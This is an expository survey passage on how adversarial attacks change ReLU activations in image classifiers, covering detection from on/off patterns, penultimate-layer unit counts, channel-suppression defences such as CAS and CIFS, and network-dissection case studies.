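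Shamir and colleagues attacked a network of 256 hidden units trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They could make it classify a 7 as any other digit by changing the same 11 pixels. In one case, the score for "7" fell from 11.98 to 4.52 and the score for "3" rose from 2.37 to 18.69. This shows how an attack can exploit switching, but it is weak evidence about small perturbations, because the pixels could take any value, including values outside the range of a real image.

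When an attack moves through many regions, comparing only the original and final images would miss units that switch and then switch back. A first-layer unit can switch at most once along a straight line, because its boundary is flat, but deeper units can switch on and then off again. Lewandowski and colleagues found on MNIST that the Hamming distance from the starting image's activation pattern sometimes shrinks as one moves further away. The missed flips don't affect the final class score, which the network computes from the final image alone. They could affect the path the attack takes, since a unit that is on for part of the way contributes to the gradient during those steps.

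### Can the on/off pattern reveal an attack?

Jamil and colleagues recorded which units were on in the 17 layers of a large network, using the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and an FGSM version of each with $\epsilon = 0.01$. As a second attack, they used DAmageNet, an existing set of 50,000 adversarial images designed to fool many different networks.

Many units were always on or always off. In the first and fourth layers, more than 10% of the units were off on every clean image, and largely the same units were off on every FGSM image. More than 10% of the units in the second layer and more than 15% in the third were always on. Results on DAmageNet were similar. The attacks evidently did not activate units that ordinary photographs never activate, at least in these early layers.

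Other units changed often. For some, the share of images on which they were on differed by about 60 percentage points between clean and FGSM images. Jamil and colleagues then looked for units that were in one state on at least 77% of the clean images and in the opposite state on at least 77% of the FGSM images, and found five. Two units in the ninth layer were usually on for clean images and off for FGSM images, while three in the tenth layer showed the reverse pattern. Since every FGSM image is an altered copy of a clean one, the attack must have flipped each of these five units on at least 54% of the images.

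Those five units were enough to build a detector that labels an image "clean" or "adversarial" by majority vote. It was right 83% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 54% added many more units, each less reliable, and raised accuracy on test images to 89.8%. A similar detector reached 90.8% on DAmageNet.

FGSM changes the on/off pattern of ResNet-50 in both directions, and consistently enough to be recognisable. How much it changes the pattern is harder to determine, because Jamil and colleagues compared averages over images. A unit that the attack switches on for 30% of the images and off for another 30% would show no difference. They also had no random-noise control, and they ask whether the method detects attacks or just any unusual image. The FGSM detector could plausibly be responding to noise in general, since it drew the most units from the second layer, and early layers respond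 to fine texture, which is what FGSM adds.

In *SafetyNet*, Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017) started from the stronger hypothesis that attacks work by producing patterns in the late ReLU layers that natural images don't produce. Their detector records which of one or more thresholds each unit's output exceeds, then compares the resulting code with codes from known clean and adversarial images. They tried it on a 32-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and on VGG19 for ImageNet. When they trained and tested it on the same attack, it did about as well as an earlier detector that used the exact activations, even though the thresholds discard most of the information about how active each unit is. It also did better than the earlier detector on attacks it had not seen in training.

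The detector's failures are more informative about the cause of the wrong label. DeepFool, an attack that stops as soon as the label changes, was sometimes hard to detect. It was much easier to detect when it continued until the network was confident in the wrong class. When Lu and colleagues designed attacks to fool the classifier and the detector together, the network's average confidence in its top label on CIFAR-10 was between 69% and 75%, compared with 95% for ordinary images. A label can apparently change while the late layers still look normal, and the unusual patterns appear mostly when the attack continues past that point. This counts against the hypothesis as Lu and colleagues state it, although a code that their detector classifies as normal may still differ from the code of the original image.

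### What activation graphs measure

Gebhart and Schrater (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Target Topological Holes in Deep Networks*, did include random noise. They treated small networks for MNIST and Fashion MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures, as graphs whose nodes are the pixels, hidden units and outputs. The strength of a connection is the absolute value of the sending node's activation times the weight. For each of 2,000 test images and their attacked versions, they added connections from strongest to weakest, recorded how groups of connected nodes formed and merged, and combined the groups into one graph. For the noise condition, they added Gaussian noise to an image until the network misclassified it.

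The average number of nodes in the graph on MNIST rose sharply under every attack:

| Input | Convolutional ReLU network | Fully connected ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 1,825 | 452 |
| L-BFGS attack | 3,285 | 733 |
| PGD | 3,433 | 823 |
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 3,724 | 1,071 |
| Gaussian noise | 3,387 | 758 |

The larger graphs under attack may not mean that attacks switch on many silent units. Noise enlarged the graph about as much as L-BFGS and PGD did. The convolutional network has 784 pixels, 2,880 convolutional units, 50 units in the next layer and 10 outputs, or 3,724 nodes in total. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, the graph contained all 3,724 for every one of the 2,000 images, and it seems unlikely that every ReLU unit fired every time.

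More likely, the graph includes units that are off. A connection's strength depends only on the sending node, so a unit that is off can join the graph as soon as its input pixels are not zero. Most of an MNIST picture is black, and almost any perturbation turns black pixels slightly grey. The graph's growth therefore doesn't measure how many units switched on.

Gebhart and Schrater's measure of how strongly the graph is connected, its average eigenvalue, did separate attacks from noise. In the convolutional network it was 0.82 for clean images, 0.39 to 0.48 for the three attacks, and 0.85 for noise. The measure depends on the strength and arrangement of connections, so we can't tell from it which units were on. The noise was also not matched to the attacks in size.

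They also trained a simple classifier to read the digit from the graphs of clean images, then tested it on the graphs of attacked images. For PGD attacks on the convolutional network, the classifier found the true digit in 87.7% of the images, all of which the network itself got wrong. Much of the original activity must therefore have survived the attack, though some of it may be the pixels of the digit, since the graph includes them.

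*Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) examined neurons that fire together in spiking networks. A spiking neuron either fires or doesn't at each time step, so any change within a step switches it on or off. The main network was a spiking ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and it processed each image for four steps. For each neuron, the study identified the neurons in the previous layer whose firing was correlated with its own, and measured how many of them had to fire together before it responded. FGSM and random noise both disturbed this relationship, mostly in the early and middle layers. Neurons that carried a lot of information about the class kept nearly the same response under FGSM.

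The study also trained a detector on these co-firing patterns. The study is less useful for finding neurons that an attack switches on, because it excluded neurons that fired fewer than 0.01 times per image on average, about 9.5% of each layer. The noise it used was also far more visible than the attack.

### How many units flip?

The most direct evidence would be separate counts of the units that an attack switches on and off in each layer, compared with the same counts for random noise of equal size. None of these studies reports such counts for a large image classifier. The closest figure is the 7.73% that Lee and Chandrakasan found for FGSM on their small CIFAR-10 network. That figure combines units switched on with units switched off, and there is no good reason to assume that it carries over to a larger network such as ResNet-50.

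In the earlier first-layer calculation with 75 inputs, an attack could flip a unit only if its pre-activation was within about 0.05 of zero. If pre-activations follow a standard normal distribution, about 4% of units are that close, so 4% is a rough upper limit. Random noise of the same size typically moves a pre-activation by about 0.006 and would flip about 0.2% of units. A real attack should flip fewer than 4%, because it is designed to reduce the classification margin and can't push every unit towards zero at once.

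Deeper layers have no such simple limit. A count would be most useful there, because units close to the output have fewer gates between them and the class scores.

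## What happens in the layer just before the class scores?

Each unit in the penultimate layer has a fixed weight for every class, and these weights determine which class scores rise when the unit's activation increases. Chitic, Topal and Leprévost (2022), in *Empirical Perturbation Analysis of Two Adversarial Attacks*, used these weights to sort the penultimate units of ten ImageNet classifiers into groups, then counted how many units in each group became more active and how many became less active under attack.

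### Ten networks under two targeted attacks

The ten networks were three DenseNets, three ResNets, two VGGs, MobileNet and MNASNet. Chitic and colleagues randomly drew ten pairs of classes, such as "brown bear" and "pirate", and chose ten photographs of the first class in each pair. The attacks had to make each network classify each photograph as the second class without changing any pixel value by more than 8/255.

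One attack was BIM, run for five steps. The other was an evolutionary algorithm, which uses only the network's output. It starts with 40 copies of the photograph, changes random pixels, favours the copies to which the network gives the highest target probability, and mixes them to produce the next generation. The comparison is useful because silent units block the gradient that BIM follows but don't hold back the evolutionary attack in the same way. A random change that switches on a helpful unit raises the target probability, so it is likely to survive.

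Chitic and colleagues kept only adversarial images that the network assigned to the target class with a probability of at least 0.999. BIM reached the target class in all 1,000 runs but met this threshold in only 549, while the evolutionary attack met it in 716. Both attacks met it for 437 combinations of network and photograph, so the analysis covers 437 adversarial images from each attack. Lu and colleagues found that late-layer activations become easier to tell from normal ones when an attack continues past the point where the label changes, so the figures below probably overstate the changes needed just to flip a label.

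A unit "supports" a class here if its weight for that class is positive, and "opposes" it if the weight is negative. The table gives the percentages of units whose activation rose, stayed exactly the same and fell under BIM, in that order, for five of the networks.

| Network | Support true class | Oppose true class | Support target | Oppose target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 49 / 0 / 51 | 65 / 0 / 35 | 67 / 0 / 33 | 50 / 0 / 50 |
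| MobileNet | 47 / 0 / 53 | 66 / 1 / 33 | 72 / 0 / 28 | 42 / 1 / 57 |
| ResNet-50 | 46 / 0 / 54 | 66 / 0 / 34 | 73 / 0 / 27 | 48 / 0 / 52 |
| VGG-16 | 20 / 53 / 27 | 19 / 75 / 6 | 31 / 56 / 13 | 10 / 73 / 18 |
| VGG-19 | 20 / 51 / 28 | 20 / 73 / 6 | 33 / 54 / 14 | 11 / 71 / 18 |

In all ten networks, more of the units that support the target class rose in activation than fell, and the same was true of the units that oppose the true class. The evolutionary attack produced almost the same pattern as BIM. In ResNet-50, for example, it raised 75% of the units that support the target class, and BIM raised 73%.

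The two rises may largely reflect the same units, because the groups overlap. A unit that supports the target and opposes the true class has a large weight difference, so raising its activation helps the attack a lot, and the increase is counted in both groups. Sorting by sign also ignores the size of the weights. A unit with a weight of 0.1 for the target and 0.5 for the true class counts as supporting the target, but raising its activation raises the true class's score more than the target's.

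### Did the attacks leave the true class's supporters alone?

Chitic and colleagues conclude that the attacks "create" features that oppose the true class and others that support the target, and have no significant effect on the existing features that support the true class. The average changes in activation under BIM seem to support this conclusion, although less clearly for the VGG networks.

| Network | Support true class | Oppose true class | Support target | Oppose target |
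|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | −0.05 | +0.21 | +0.30 | −0.07 |
| MobileNet | −0.05 | +0.26 | +0.38 | −0.15 |
| ResNet-50 | −0.05 | +0.20 | +0.32 | −0.05 |
| VGG-16 | −0.16 | +0.23 | +0.35 | −0.17 |
| VGG-19 | −0.17 | +0.20 | +0.29 | −0.17 |

Although the average change is near zero, nearly every unit that supports the true class changed in ResNet-50, with 46% rising and 54% falling. The true class's score can drop even if the average stays at zero, because the weights differ. Suppose one unit has a weight of 0.5 for the true class and falls by 0.3, while another has a weight of 0.1 and rises by 0.3. The average change is zero, but the true class's score falls by 0.12. Some units that support the true class also support the target, so raising them increases the target's score, and their rises may offset falls elsewhere in the group.

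A control experiment supports the conclusion better. Chitic and colleagues showed the other nine networks the images made to fool DenseNet-121. These images rarely produce the target label in another network, so they show what a similar perturbation does when it isn't fitted to the network. In ResNet-50, 73% of the units that support the target class rose under the network's own attack, but only 52% rose with DenseNet-121's BIM images. Of the units that oppose the true class, 66% rose under the network's own attack and 54% with the borrowed images. However, the units that support the true class fell slightly less often under ResNet-50's own attack (54%) than with the borrowed images (58%).

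The successful attack differs, at least by this count, in the units it raises. The count doesn't measure the size of the changes, so the units that support the true class may have fallen further under the network's own attack.

The control also suggests that the clearer drop in the VGG networks may not be specific to attacks made against them. Among the VGG-16 units that support the true class and changed at all, 58% fell under the network's own attack and 59% fell with the borrowed images. Perhaps many of these units respond strongly to the original photograph, so almost any disturbance is more likely to lower them than raise them. VGG-16's own attack did change a larger share of the supporting units, 47% compared with 37% for the borrowed images.

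Chitic and colleagues also tried a similar analysis on the convolutional layers. There, adversarial noise and random noise gave identical results, and they concluded that those layers need a more detailed method. An attack may still differ from noise in which units it changes together and by how much. But it does mean that rises and falls in the convolutional layers, counted this way, can't be taken as a sign of an attack. (Chitic's doctoral thesis, *Evolutionary Algorithm-based Adversarial Attacks Against Image Classification Convolutional Neural Networks*, contains the same penultimate-layer study and the same remark, so it isn't independent evidence.)

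### How many of the rising units started at zero?

The word "create" suggests that the features were absent before the attack. The counts don't show this directly, because they don't separate units that started at zero from units that were already on.

In the VGG networks, between half and three quarters of the units had exactly the same output before and after the attack. Chitic and colleagues point this out but don't explain it. These units were probably off both times. VGG's penultimate layer consists of 4,096 fully connected ReLU units, and one that was on would almost certainly have changed at least slightly.

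The other eight networks, in their standard form, average each channel over all its positions before applying the final weights. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, describe the same arrangement in ResNet-18. In ResNet-50, a channel has 49 positions at this stage, and its average is zero only if all 49 are off. If each position were off 80% of the time, independently of the others, this would happen about once in 56,000 cases. Neighbouring positions are not independent, so it should happen more often than that, but at most 0.02% of ResNet-50's units stayed exactly the same. MNASNet had the most unchanged units of the eight, but still only 3% to 9%.

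Averaged channels are therefore almost never off, so nearly every change counts as a change in an active unit, no matter how many positions switched on. A later paper, *Improving robustness of convolutional neural networks using element-wise activation scaling* (2023), also looks below the level of the channel and proposes a defence that rescales individual elements instead of applying one factor to a whole channel.

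For the VGG networks, the control allows a rough estimate of how many units switched on, assuming that every unchanged unit was off both times. With DenseNet-121's BIM images, 76% of the VGG-16 units that support the target did not change, so at least 76% must have been off on the original photographs. Under VGG-16's own attack, only 56% did not change, so at least 20% must have switched on. Since 31% rose in total, about two thirds of the increases came from units that had been off.

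| Network and attack | Off on the original (at least) | Stayed off | Switched on (at least) | Rose in total | Switched on, as a share of rises (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, BIM | 76% | 56% | 20% | 31% | 65% |
| VGG-16, evolutionary | 78% | 53% | 25% | 36% | 71% |
| VGG-19, BIM | 78% | 54% | 24% | 33% | 74% |
| VGG-19, evolutionary | 80% | 53% | 27% | 35% | 75% |

The same calculation for units that oppose the true class gives at least 68% for VGG-16 under BIM.

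This estimate is an inference from the published percentages, and Chitic and colleagues did not make it. Its weakness is that the control used the 48 photographs for which both attacks on DenseNet-121 succeeded, whereas the VGG figures come from 61 photographs for VGG-16 and 56 for VGG-19. The sets overlap but are not the same. Still, a difference of 20 to 27 percentage points seems too large to come from the choice of photographs alone.

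If the estimate is roughly right, "create" fairly describes what happened in the VGG networks, at least by number of units. But the switched-on units may not have contributed two thirds of the change in the score. A unit that comes on at 0.01 contributes very little in the four-way division of the margin, and Chitic and colleagues don't report the size of the changes separately for units that started at zero.

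The evolutionary attack switched on slightly more units than BIM in both networks. We would expect this if blocked gradients limit BIM, but the difference is small and the two attacks differ in many other ways.

### Channels that clean images rarely activate

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) asked more directly whether attacks activate channels that ordinary images barely activate. They trained ResNet-18 and VGG16 on CIFAR-10, averaged each of the penultimate layer's 512 channels over its spatial positions, and compared the averages for clean test images with those for the same images after 20 steps of PGD. In the normally trained networks, the averages were generally higher for the attacked images.

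Bai and colleagues then counted how often each channel was active on images of one class. They called a channel active if its average exceeded 1% of the largest activation among the 512 channels. In the normally trained ResNet-18, attacked images often activated channels that clean images of that class rarely did. The channels that clean images activated most often became active less often under attack. Attacked images also activated the channels more evenly in a ResNet-152 tested on 5,900 ImageNet photographs of dogs, although Bai and colleagues allowed pixel changes of up to 16/255 in that test.

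They plotted clean and attacked images separately, so the plots don't show what the attack did to each image. But a large difference in frequency means the attack must have pushed the channel across the threshold on many images, as with the units that Jamil and colleagues counted. Many channels therefore became active by this definition.

However, a channel that crosses the 1% threshold was not necessarily inactive before the attack. A channel slightly below the threshold may already have positions that fire, and an attack can push it over the threshold just by making them fire more strongly.

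The cutoff also moves with the strongest channel, so if an attack lowers the largest average, a weak channel can become "active" without changing. Bai and colleagues therefore warn against comparing frequencies between networks. They found the same general pattern with cutoffs of 0.5% and 5%, but they show this only for networks trained on adversarial images, whereas the clearest case of newly active channels was in the normally trained network.

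### Redundant channels, or channels for other classes?

Bai and colleagues call the rarely active channels redundant, meaning that they contribute little to recognising the class, though a channel that is redundant for airplanes may be essential for ships. Attacked images may use the channels more evenly for another reason. The attack was untargeted, so it can make the network classify some airplanes as birds, others as ships and others as cats. Suppose a network has 50 channels for each of ten classes. Clean airplanes activate only the 50 airplane channels, while each attacked airplane activates only the 50 channels of some other class, with all nine equally common. Across all the attacked airplanes, each of those 450 channels is active on about 11% of the images, which looks much more uniform even though each image still activates exactly 50 channels.

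Results from Yan and colleagues fit this explanation better. They used the same 1% threshold on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, but sorted the channels by their final weight for the true class. PGD fooled the normally trained network on every test image. In that network, clean images strongly and frequently activated the channels with positive weights, while attacked images tended to amplify the channels with negative weights. The channels that the attack amplifies therefore tend to count against the true class and are not simply idle.

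This agrees with Chitic and colleagues, who also found that the activations of units opposing the true class rose. The two sets of evidence on switched-on units agree only loosely, because the VGG estimate concerns units that were exactly zero, whereas Bai and colleagues counted ResNet-18 channels that had low activation but were perhaps not at zero. Bai and colleagues also noticed that their VGG16 had many more channels at zero than their ResNet-18. VGG16 shrinks a 32×32 image to a very small map before this layer, so each channel's average probably covers few positions and can still be exactly zero.

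### Why the findings on the true class differ

On channels that support the true class, the results conflict. Bai and colleagues saw the most frequently active ones become less active, whereas Chitic and colleagues found little net change outside the VGG networks. The type of attack may explain part of the difference. If $p_k$ is the probability that the network gives class $k$, the usual loss for the true class $y$ changes with the logits as follows:

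$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_y} = p_y - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k} = p_k \quad \text{for } k \neq y$$

An untargeted attack raises this loss. Once the network assigns nearly all the probability to a wrong class, $p_y$ is close to zero and the first term is close to −1, so the attack keeps pushing the true class's logit down at almost full strength even though the predicted label has already changed.

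A targeted attack lowers the same loss with the target in place of $y$. It pushes the target's logit up and each other logit down in proportion to that class's current probability. At the start, when the network gives the true class almost all the probability, nearly all the downward push falls on that class. Later it falls mostly on whichever non-target classes still have high probability, which may not include the true one. Twenty steps of untargeted PGD could therefore suppress the neurons that support the true class much more than five steps of targeted BIM.

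None of these studies tested this explanation by running both kinds of attack on the same network. The datasets also differ, since CIFAR-10 has ten classes and ImageNet has a thousand.

### Training networks to keep the extra channels quiet

If the newly active channels cause the wrong label, a network trained to suppress them should be harder to fool. Bai and colleagues tested this with Channel-wise Activation Suppressing (CAS). They attached a small linear classifier to the averaged channels and used its weights for each class to measure how much each channel matters to that class. During training, the network multiplies each channel by its weight for the true class. At test time the true class is unknown, so the network uses the weights for the class that the small classifier predicts.

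Adversarial training alone, in which the network learns from attacked images, made channels fire at similar rates on clean and attacked images, but many rarely used channels still came on under attack. Adding CAS made these channels much quieter and raised ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD from 46.50% to 48.88%. With the small classifier attached but no multiplication of the channels, accuracy was only 44.20%, so the improvement depended on the suppression.

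The size of the improvement depended on which version of the network was tested. Under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks, Bai and colleagues still measured a gain in accuracy from 41.90% to 44.74% at the end of training. But for the best version of each network saved during training, the gain was less than one percentage point.

Yan and colleagues then varied how much the attacker tried to fool the small classifiers inside a CAS network. When the attacker ignored them, accuracy under PGD was 88.45%, higher than the 86.73% on clean images, so the attack had evidently followed a misleading gradient. When the attacker targeted only one of the small classifiers, accuracy dropped to 45.29%, slightly below the 46.62% of a network without CAS. Bai and colleagues had tried a similar attack on their own version and still found a small benefit.

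Yan and colleagues also object that CAS was never shown to suppress the right channels. Their method, CIFS, uses the gradient to estimate how much each channel contributes to the two most likely classes, then weakens the channels that contribute negatively. Reducing these negative channels to almost nothing raised accuracy under PGD from 46.64% to 49.87%, and also scaling the remaining channels by their relevance to those classes raised it to 51.23%.

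Part of this gain came from reduced overfitting late in training. When Yan and colleagues compared the best saved version of each ResNet-18 under 100 steps of PGD, accuracy was 49.76% with CIFS and 49.47% without it. *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) later reported almost identical results under AutoAttack: 44.11% for plain adversarial training, 44.23% with CAS and 43.94% with CIFS.

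The results of that 2023 work also cast doubt on suppressing the suspect activations. Its method learns to divide the activations after ResNet-18's last block into helpful ones, which help the network give the right label, and harmful ones, which are responsible for its most likely mistake. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 45.82% with the helpful activations alone and 46.41% when the network adjusted the harmful ones and put them back. Even before adjustment, the harmful activations carried information about the true class. Their five nearest neighbours among the features of clean images gave the right class 54.69% of the time.

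These defences are only an indirect test of whether switched-on channels cause the wrong label, because training with them changes the whole network, including what each channel responds to. But the stronger version of CIFS shows that an attack can succeed without switching on many channels. That network's predictions depend on a few channels, and most of the others have small weights and are usually inactive, yet PGD still lowered its accuracy from 83.86% to 51.23%.

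## Which concept detectors rise and which fall?

The final weights show which classes a unit supports, but not what in a picture makes it respond. Network dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, matches each channel to a visual concept such as "bed" or "snow". If an attack makes a network mistake a ski resort for a bedroom, we can check whether the snow channel falls and the bed channel rises. Ideally we would also learn whether the bed channel was inactive before the attack.

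### How network dissection labels a channel

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied the method to a VGG-16 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Its last convolutional layer has 512 channels, each with 14×14 positions. A channel's cutoff was the level that its output exceeds at 1% of positions over all images, instead of the 0.5% used in 2017. A separate segmentation network marked where each of 1,825 concepts appeared in the same images. The score for a channel $u$ and a concept $c$ is their intersection over union:

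$$\text{IoU}(u,c) = \frac{P(u \text{ above its cutoff and } c \text{ present})}{P(u \text{ above its cutoff or } c \text{ present})}$$

Suppose lamps cover 2% of all positions, and half of a channel's strongest 1% of responses fall on lamps. The intersection is 0.5% and the union is 1% + 2% − 0.5% = 2.5%, so the IoU is 20%. Bau and colleagues label each channel with its highest-scoring concept and leave out matches with an IoU below 4% when they list a layer's detectors.

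Many IoU scores are low. The airplane detector in this network scored only 9.0%, although a simple threshold on its peak output separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even the best examples in the 2017 work reach only 30%, and that few channels of a ResNet exceed 4%. Scores are low partly because the tight cutoff counts only a channel's strongest responses. If a concept covers 25% of all positions and a channel's strong responses cover 1%, the channel can't score above 4%, even if all those responses fall on the concept.

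Another objection in the same work is that an overlap doesn't show what the network uses the channel for. Bau and colleagues partly answered this in 2020 by ranking channels by how much accuracy on a class drops when each channel's output is set to zero. Still, a label like "bed" is best read as a description of what activates the channel most on ordinary photographs. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* found that single channels match concepts better than random mixtures of channels do, though a concept may be spread over several channels.

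### From ski resort to bedroom

Bau and colleagues used the Carlini-Wagner attack to change the label of a photograph from "ski resort" to "bedroom". They looked at the four channels most important to each class. The peak outputs of the snow, mountain, house and tree detectors fell. The outputs of the detectors for beds, people's heads and sofas rose in places where the photograph showed none of these things.

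They also attacked 1,000 images towards various wrong classes. The peaks changed most in the channels most important to the original class and the target class. This result uses the absolute size of each change, so only the ski resort result shows which peaks rise and which fall. A peak is the output at one of 196 positions, so it can rise while the channel's average falls. A rise of a given size can also start from zero or from a high level.

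The fall of the ski-resort detectors seems to conflict with the results of Chitic and colleagues, who also used targeted attacks but found little net change among units supporting the true class in most networks. The results may differ because the two groups measured different units. Chitic and colleagues averaged over every unit with a positive weight for the true class, while Bau and colleagues picked the four channels out of 512 whose removal most hurt ski-resort classification. An attack could lower the few units that most strongly support the true class while changes in hundreds of weaker ones roughly cancel out.

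### Promotion and suppression

Xu and colleagues described attacks as a mixture of promotion and suppression, and they defined a ratio to measure the mixture. The ratio is about regions of the image, not units. They divided an attacked image into squares of 13×13 pixels, removed the perturbation from one square at a time, and recorded how far the logits moved back. If removing it from square $i$ lowers the target's logit by $d_{t,i}$ and raises the true class's logit by $d_{0,i}$, the promotion-suppression ratio is

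$$r_i = \log_2\!\left(\frac{d_{t,i}}{d_{0,i}}\right)$$

Xu and colleagues replace negative values of $d$ with a small positive number so that the logarithm is defined. A ratio above 1 means the square's effect on the target is more than twice its effect on the true class, and they call the perturbation there promotion-dominated. They call it suppression-dominated if the ratio is below −1, and balanced if the ratio is in between. For example, if the target's logit drops by 0.6 and the true class's recovers by 0.2, the ratio is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$, so the square mainly promotes the target.

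Xu and colleagues examined 5,000 adversarial examples, made with four attacks on two ImageNet classifiers. Perturbations tended to affect the logits of the true and target classes more in the squares of the image where they were stronger. This relationship was weaker for the iterative version of FGSM, which changes every pixel. In one example, they made a network label a flatworm as a knot while changing only the regions it relied on to recognise the flatworm. This restriction raised the largest distortion in any square from 0.25 to 1.2. They infer that suppressing the true class is an inefficient way to reach a chosen target, which is plausible, though the evidence is a single image.

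An attack can raise the target's logit without raising any unit's activation, because the logit also rises when a unit with a negative weight for the target becomes weaker or switches off. We therefore can't infer from the ratio which units rose.

To look at units, Xu and colleagues ran a separate test on ResNet-152. They used Broden, the image collection with pixel-level concept labels from the original network dissection work, and attacked its images with untargeted PGD. For each channel $k$ they made a mask $M_k(x)$ that is 1 wherever the channel's output reaches the top 5% of its values over the dataset, and 0 elsewhere. They then measured the channel's sensitivity as the average change in that mask:

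$$v(k) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|M_k(x) - M_k(x')\big\|_2$$

In each of four layers, the researchers compared the IoU scores of the most sensitive channels, from the top 10 to the top 100, with those of the same number of randomly chosen channels. The sensitive channels scored higher in most comparisons (p < 0.05). The link between sensitivity and IoU was stronger in the two deeper layers, where more channels detect objects and parts. Attacks on this network thus disturbed recognisable concept detectors more than other channels.

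"Active" here means a top-5% response. Suppose a channel's cutoff is 3.0. If an attack raises its output at some position from 2.9 to 3.1, the mask changes and the channel appears to switch on. If the attack raises the output from 0 to 2.5, the mask stays the same. The test can therefore miss a silent channel that switches on, and a channel it counts as promoted may already have been responding. The sensitivity measure also doesn't distinguish between regions appearing and disappearing.

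The evidence on which detectors rise and which fall comes from two illustrated cases. When the attack turned a table lamp into a studio couch, lamp detectors in the last block responded less and sofa detectors responded more. A channel for the colour orange in an early layer also weakened. When the attack turned an airliner into a seashore, airplane detectors weakened and beach detectors strengthened, but an early channel for blue kept responding. Xu and colleagues point out that blue fits both the sky around an airliner and the sea. An attacker would gain little by changing a feature that supports both classes.

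### Successful and failed attacks

Seeing how regular these changes are takes more than individual images. In *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, Kulkarni and Weng (2024) averaged activations over the CIFAR-10 test images instead of using peaks, and linked channels directly to classes instead of concepts. They ranked the channels by importance to each class and attacked five networks with 50 steps of PGD. The table gives the average change in activation as a percentage of the original value. Each row is named after the network's training method, and the last column averages over all classes except the true one.

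| Network | Successful attacks: true class | Successful attacks: predicted class | Failed attacks: true class | Failed attacks: other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | −18% | +16% | −51% | −20% |
| NuAT | −63% | +57% | −85% | −7% |
| OAAT | −21% | +20% | −52% | −14% |
| DAJAT | −45% | +47% | −40% | +5% |
| TRADES-AWP | −20% | +23% | −13% | +13% |
| Average | −33% | +33% | −48% | −4% |

In every network, successful attacks lowered the activation of channels important to the true class and raised the activation of those important to the wrongly predicted class. The activation of channels important to the remaining classes changed by less than 3%.

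In the first three networks, failed attacks lowered the true class's channels even more than successful attacks did, yet the label stayed correct. They also lowered the other classes' channels, which may be why no other class overtook the true class. In the last two networks, failed attacks raised the other classes' channels on average. Kulkarni and Weng describe failed attacks as lowering all neurons, which is true of the five-network average but not of these two networks.

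The comparison is confounded because attacks succeed and fail on different images. Images that resist attack may activate the true class's channels strongly to begin with, so that activation can fall further. All five networks had also trained on adversarial images, so the percentages may not hold for networks trained without them.

The same percentage change is a larger amount for channels that start at a higher level. On a correctly classified image, the true class's channels probably start well above those of the class that later wins. If the two groups start at 6 and 1.5, a fall of a third removes 2 from the first, while a rise of a third adds only 0.5 to the second. A percentage rise also requires a starting level above zero, so the winning class's channels must have been somewhat active as a group before the attack, though some individual channels may have been silent.

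### Wheel detectors that trade places

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) report the most detailed observations of individual channels in *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*. They built a tool for browsing the last convolutional layer and tried it on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. Seven steps of PGD fooled this network on all 8,200 test images it had classified correctly.

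One of the attacks made the network label a plane as a car. Channel 476 responded to the plane's wheels and tail on the clean image and to almost nothing on the attacked one. Channel 214 was inactive on the clean image and responded to the wheels on the attacked one. Li and colleagues found the reverse for cars mistaken for planes. Channel 214 responded to the wheels of clean cars, and channel 476 responded to them instead after the attack. The network apparently has separate wheel detectors for cars and planes, and the attack moves the response from one to the other.

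They found a similar pair of channels in a second network, trained on scene photographs. An attack changed the network's classification of an image from boxing ring to martial arts gym. It suppressed channel 470, which responded to the ropes, and excited channel 29, which responded to the people inside the ring.

Channel 214 looks like a silent detector switching on, but Li and colleagues plot activations multiplied by final weights, so a value near zero can come from a small weight as well as from a small activation. Their pictures of what a channel responds to suggest that the activation was low, but these show only regions above an adjustable threshold. Both pairs come from the extreme ends of a ranking of all the layer's channels, so they are examples of what can happen and may not be typical.

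Other channels changed where they responded. Channel 403 responded to the cat's face in a clean photograph and to its feet after the attack changed the label to "dog". Its activation multiplied by its weight stayed about the same. On dogs mistaken for cats, its response moved from the feet to the face. The channel as a whole stayed on, but in the cat photograph, the parts of it covering the face may have switched off and those covering the feet may have switched on.

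Li and colleagues partly attribute the mistake to the channel's shift from face to feet, but that shift can't have flipped the label by itself. The network pools each channel into a single number before applying the final weights. If that number is the same before and after the attack, the channel contributes the same amount to every class score, wherever in the image it responds. The shift may still reflect changes in earlier layers that also alter other channels.

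On the clean picture of the plane, 95 of the 512 channels (19%) were inactive. Li and colleagues call these neurons "dead" and suggest leaving them out of further analysis, although they are only known to be inactive on this one picture. A test of whether attacks switch on inactive neurons would have to include them, because channel 214 was also inactive on that picture before the attack.

### A bird-head detector that fires without birds

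*Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2017) gives reason to doubt that, when a "bed" detector rises on an attacked image of a ski resort, the attack has drawn something faintly bed-like into the snow. Dong, Su and colleagues attacked each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images towards the ten classes that AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 ranked least likely, which gave 500,000 adversarial images. Each perturbation had to fool all three networks.

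For every neuron, researchers collected the 1% of real images and the 1% of adversarial images that activated it most strongly. One neuron in VGG-16 responded to birds' heads in real images. The adversarial images that activated it most strongly showed all kinds of objects, most of which the network had misclassified as birds. Adversarial images of birds that the network labelled as something else did not activate it.

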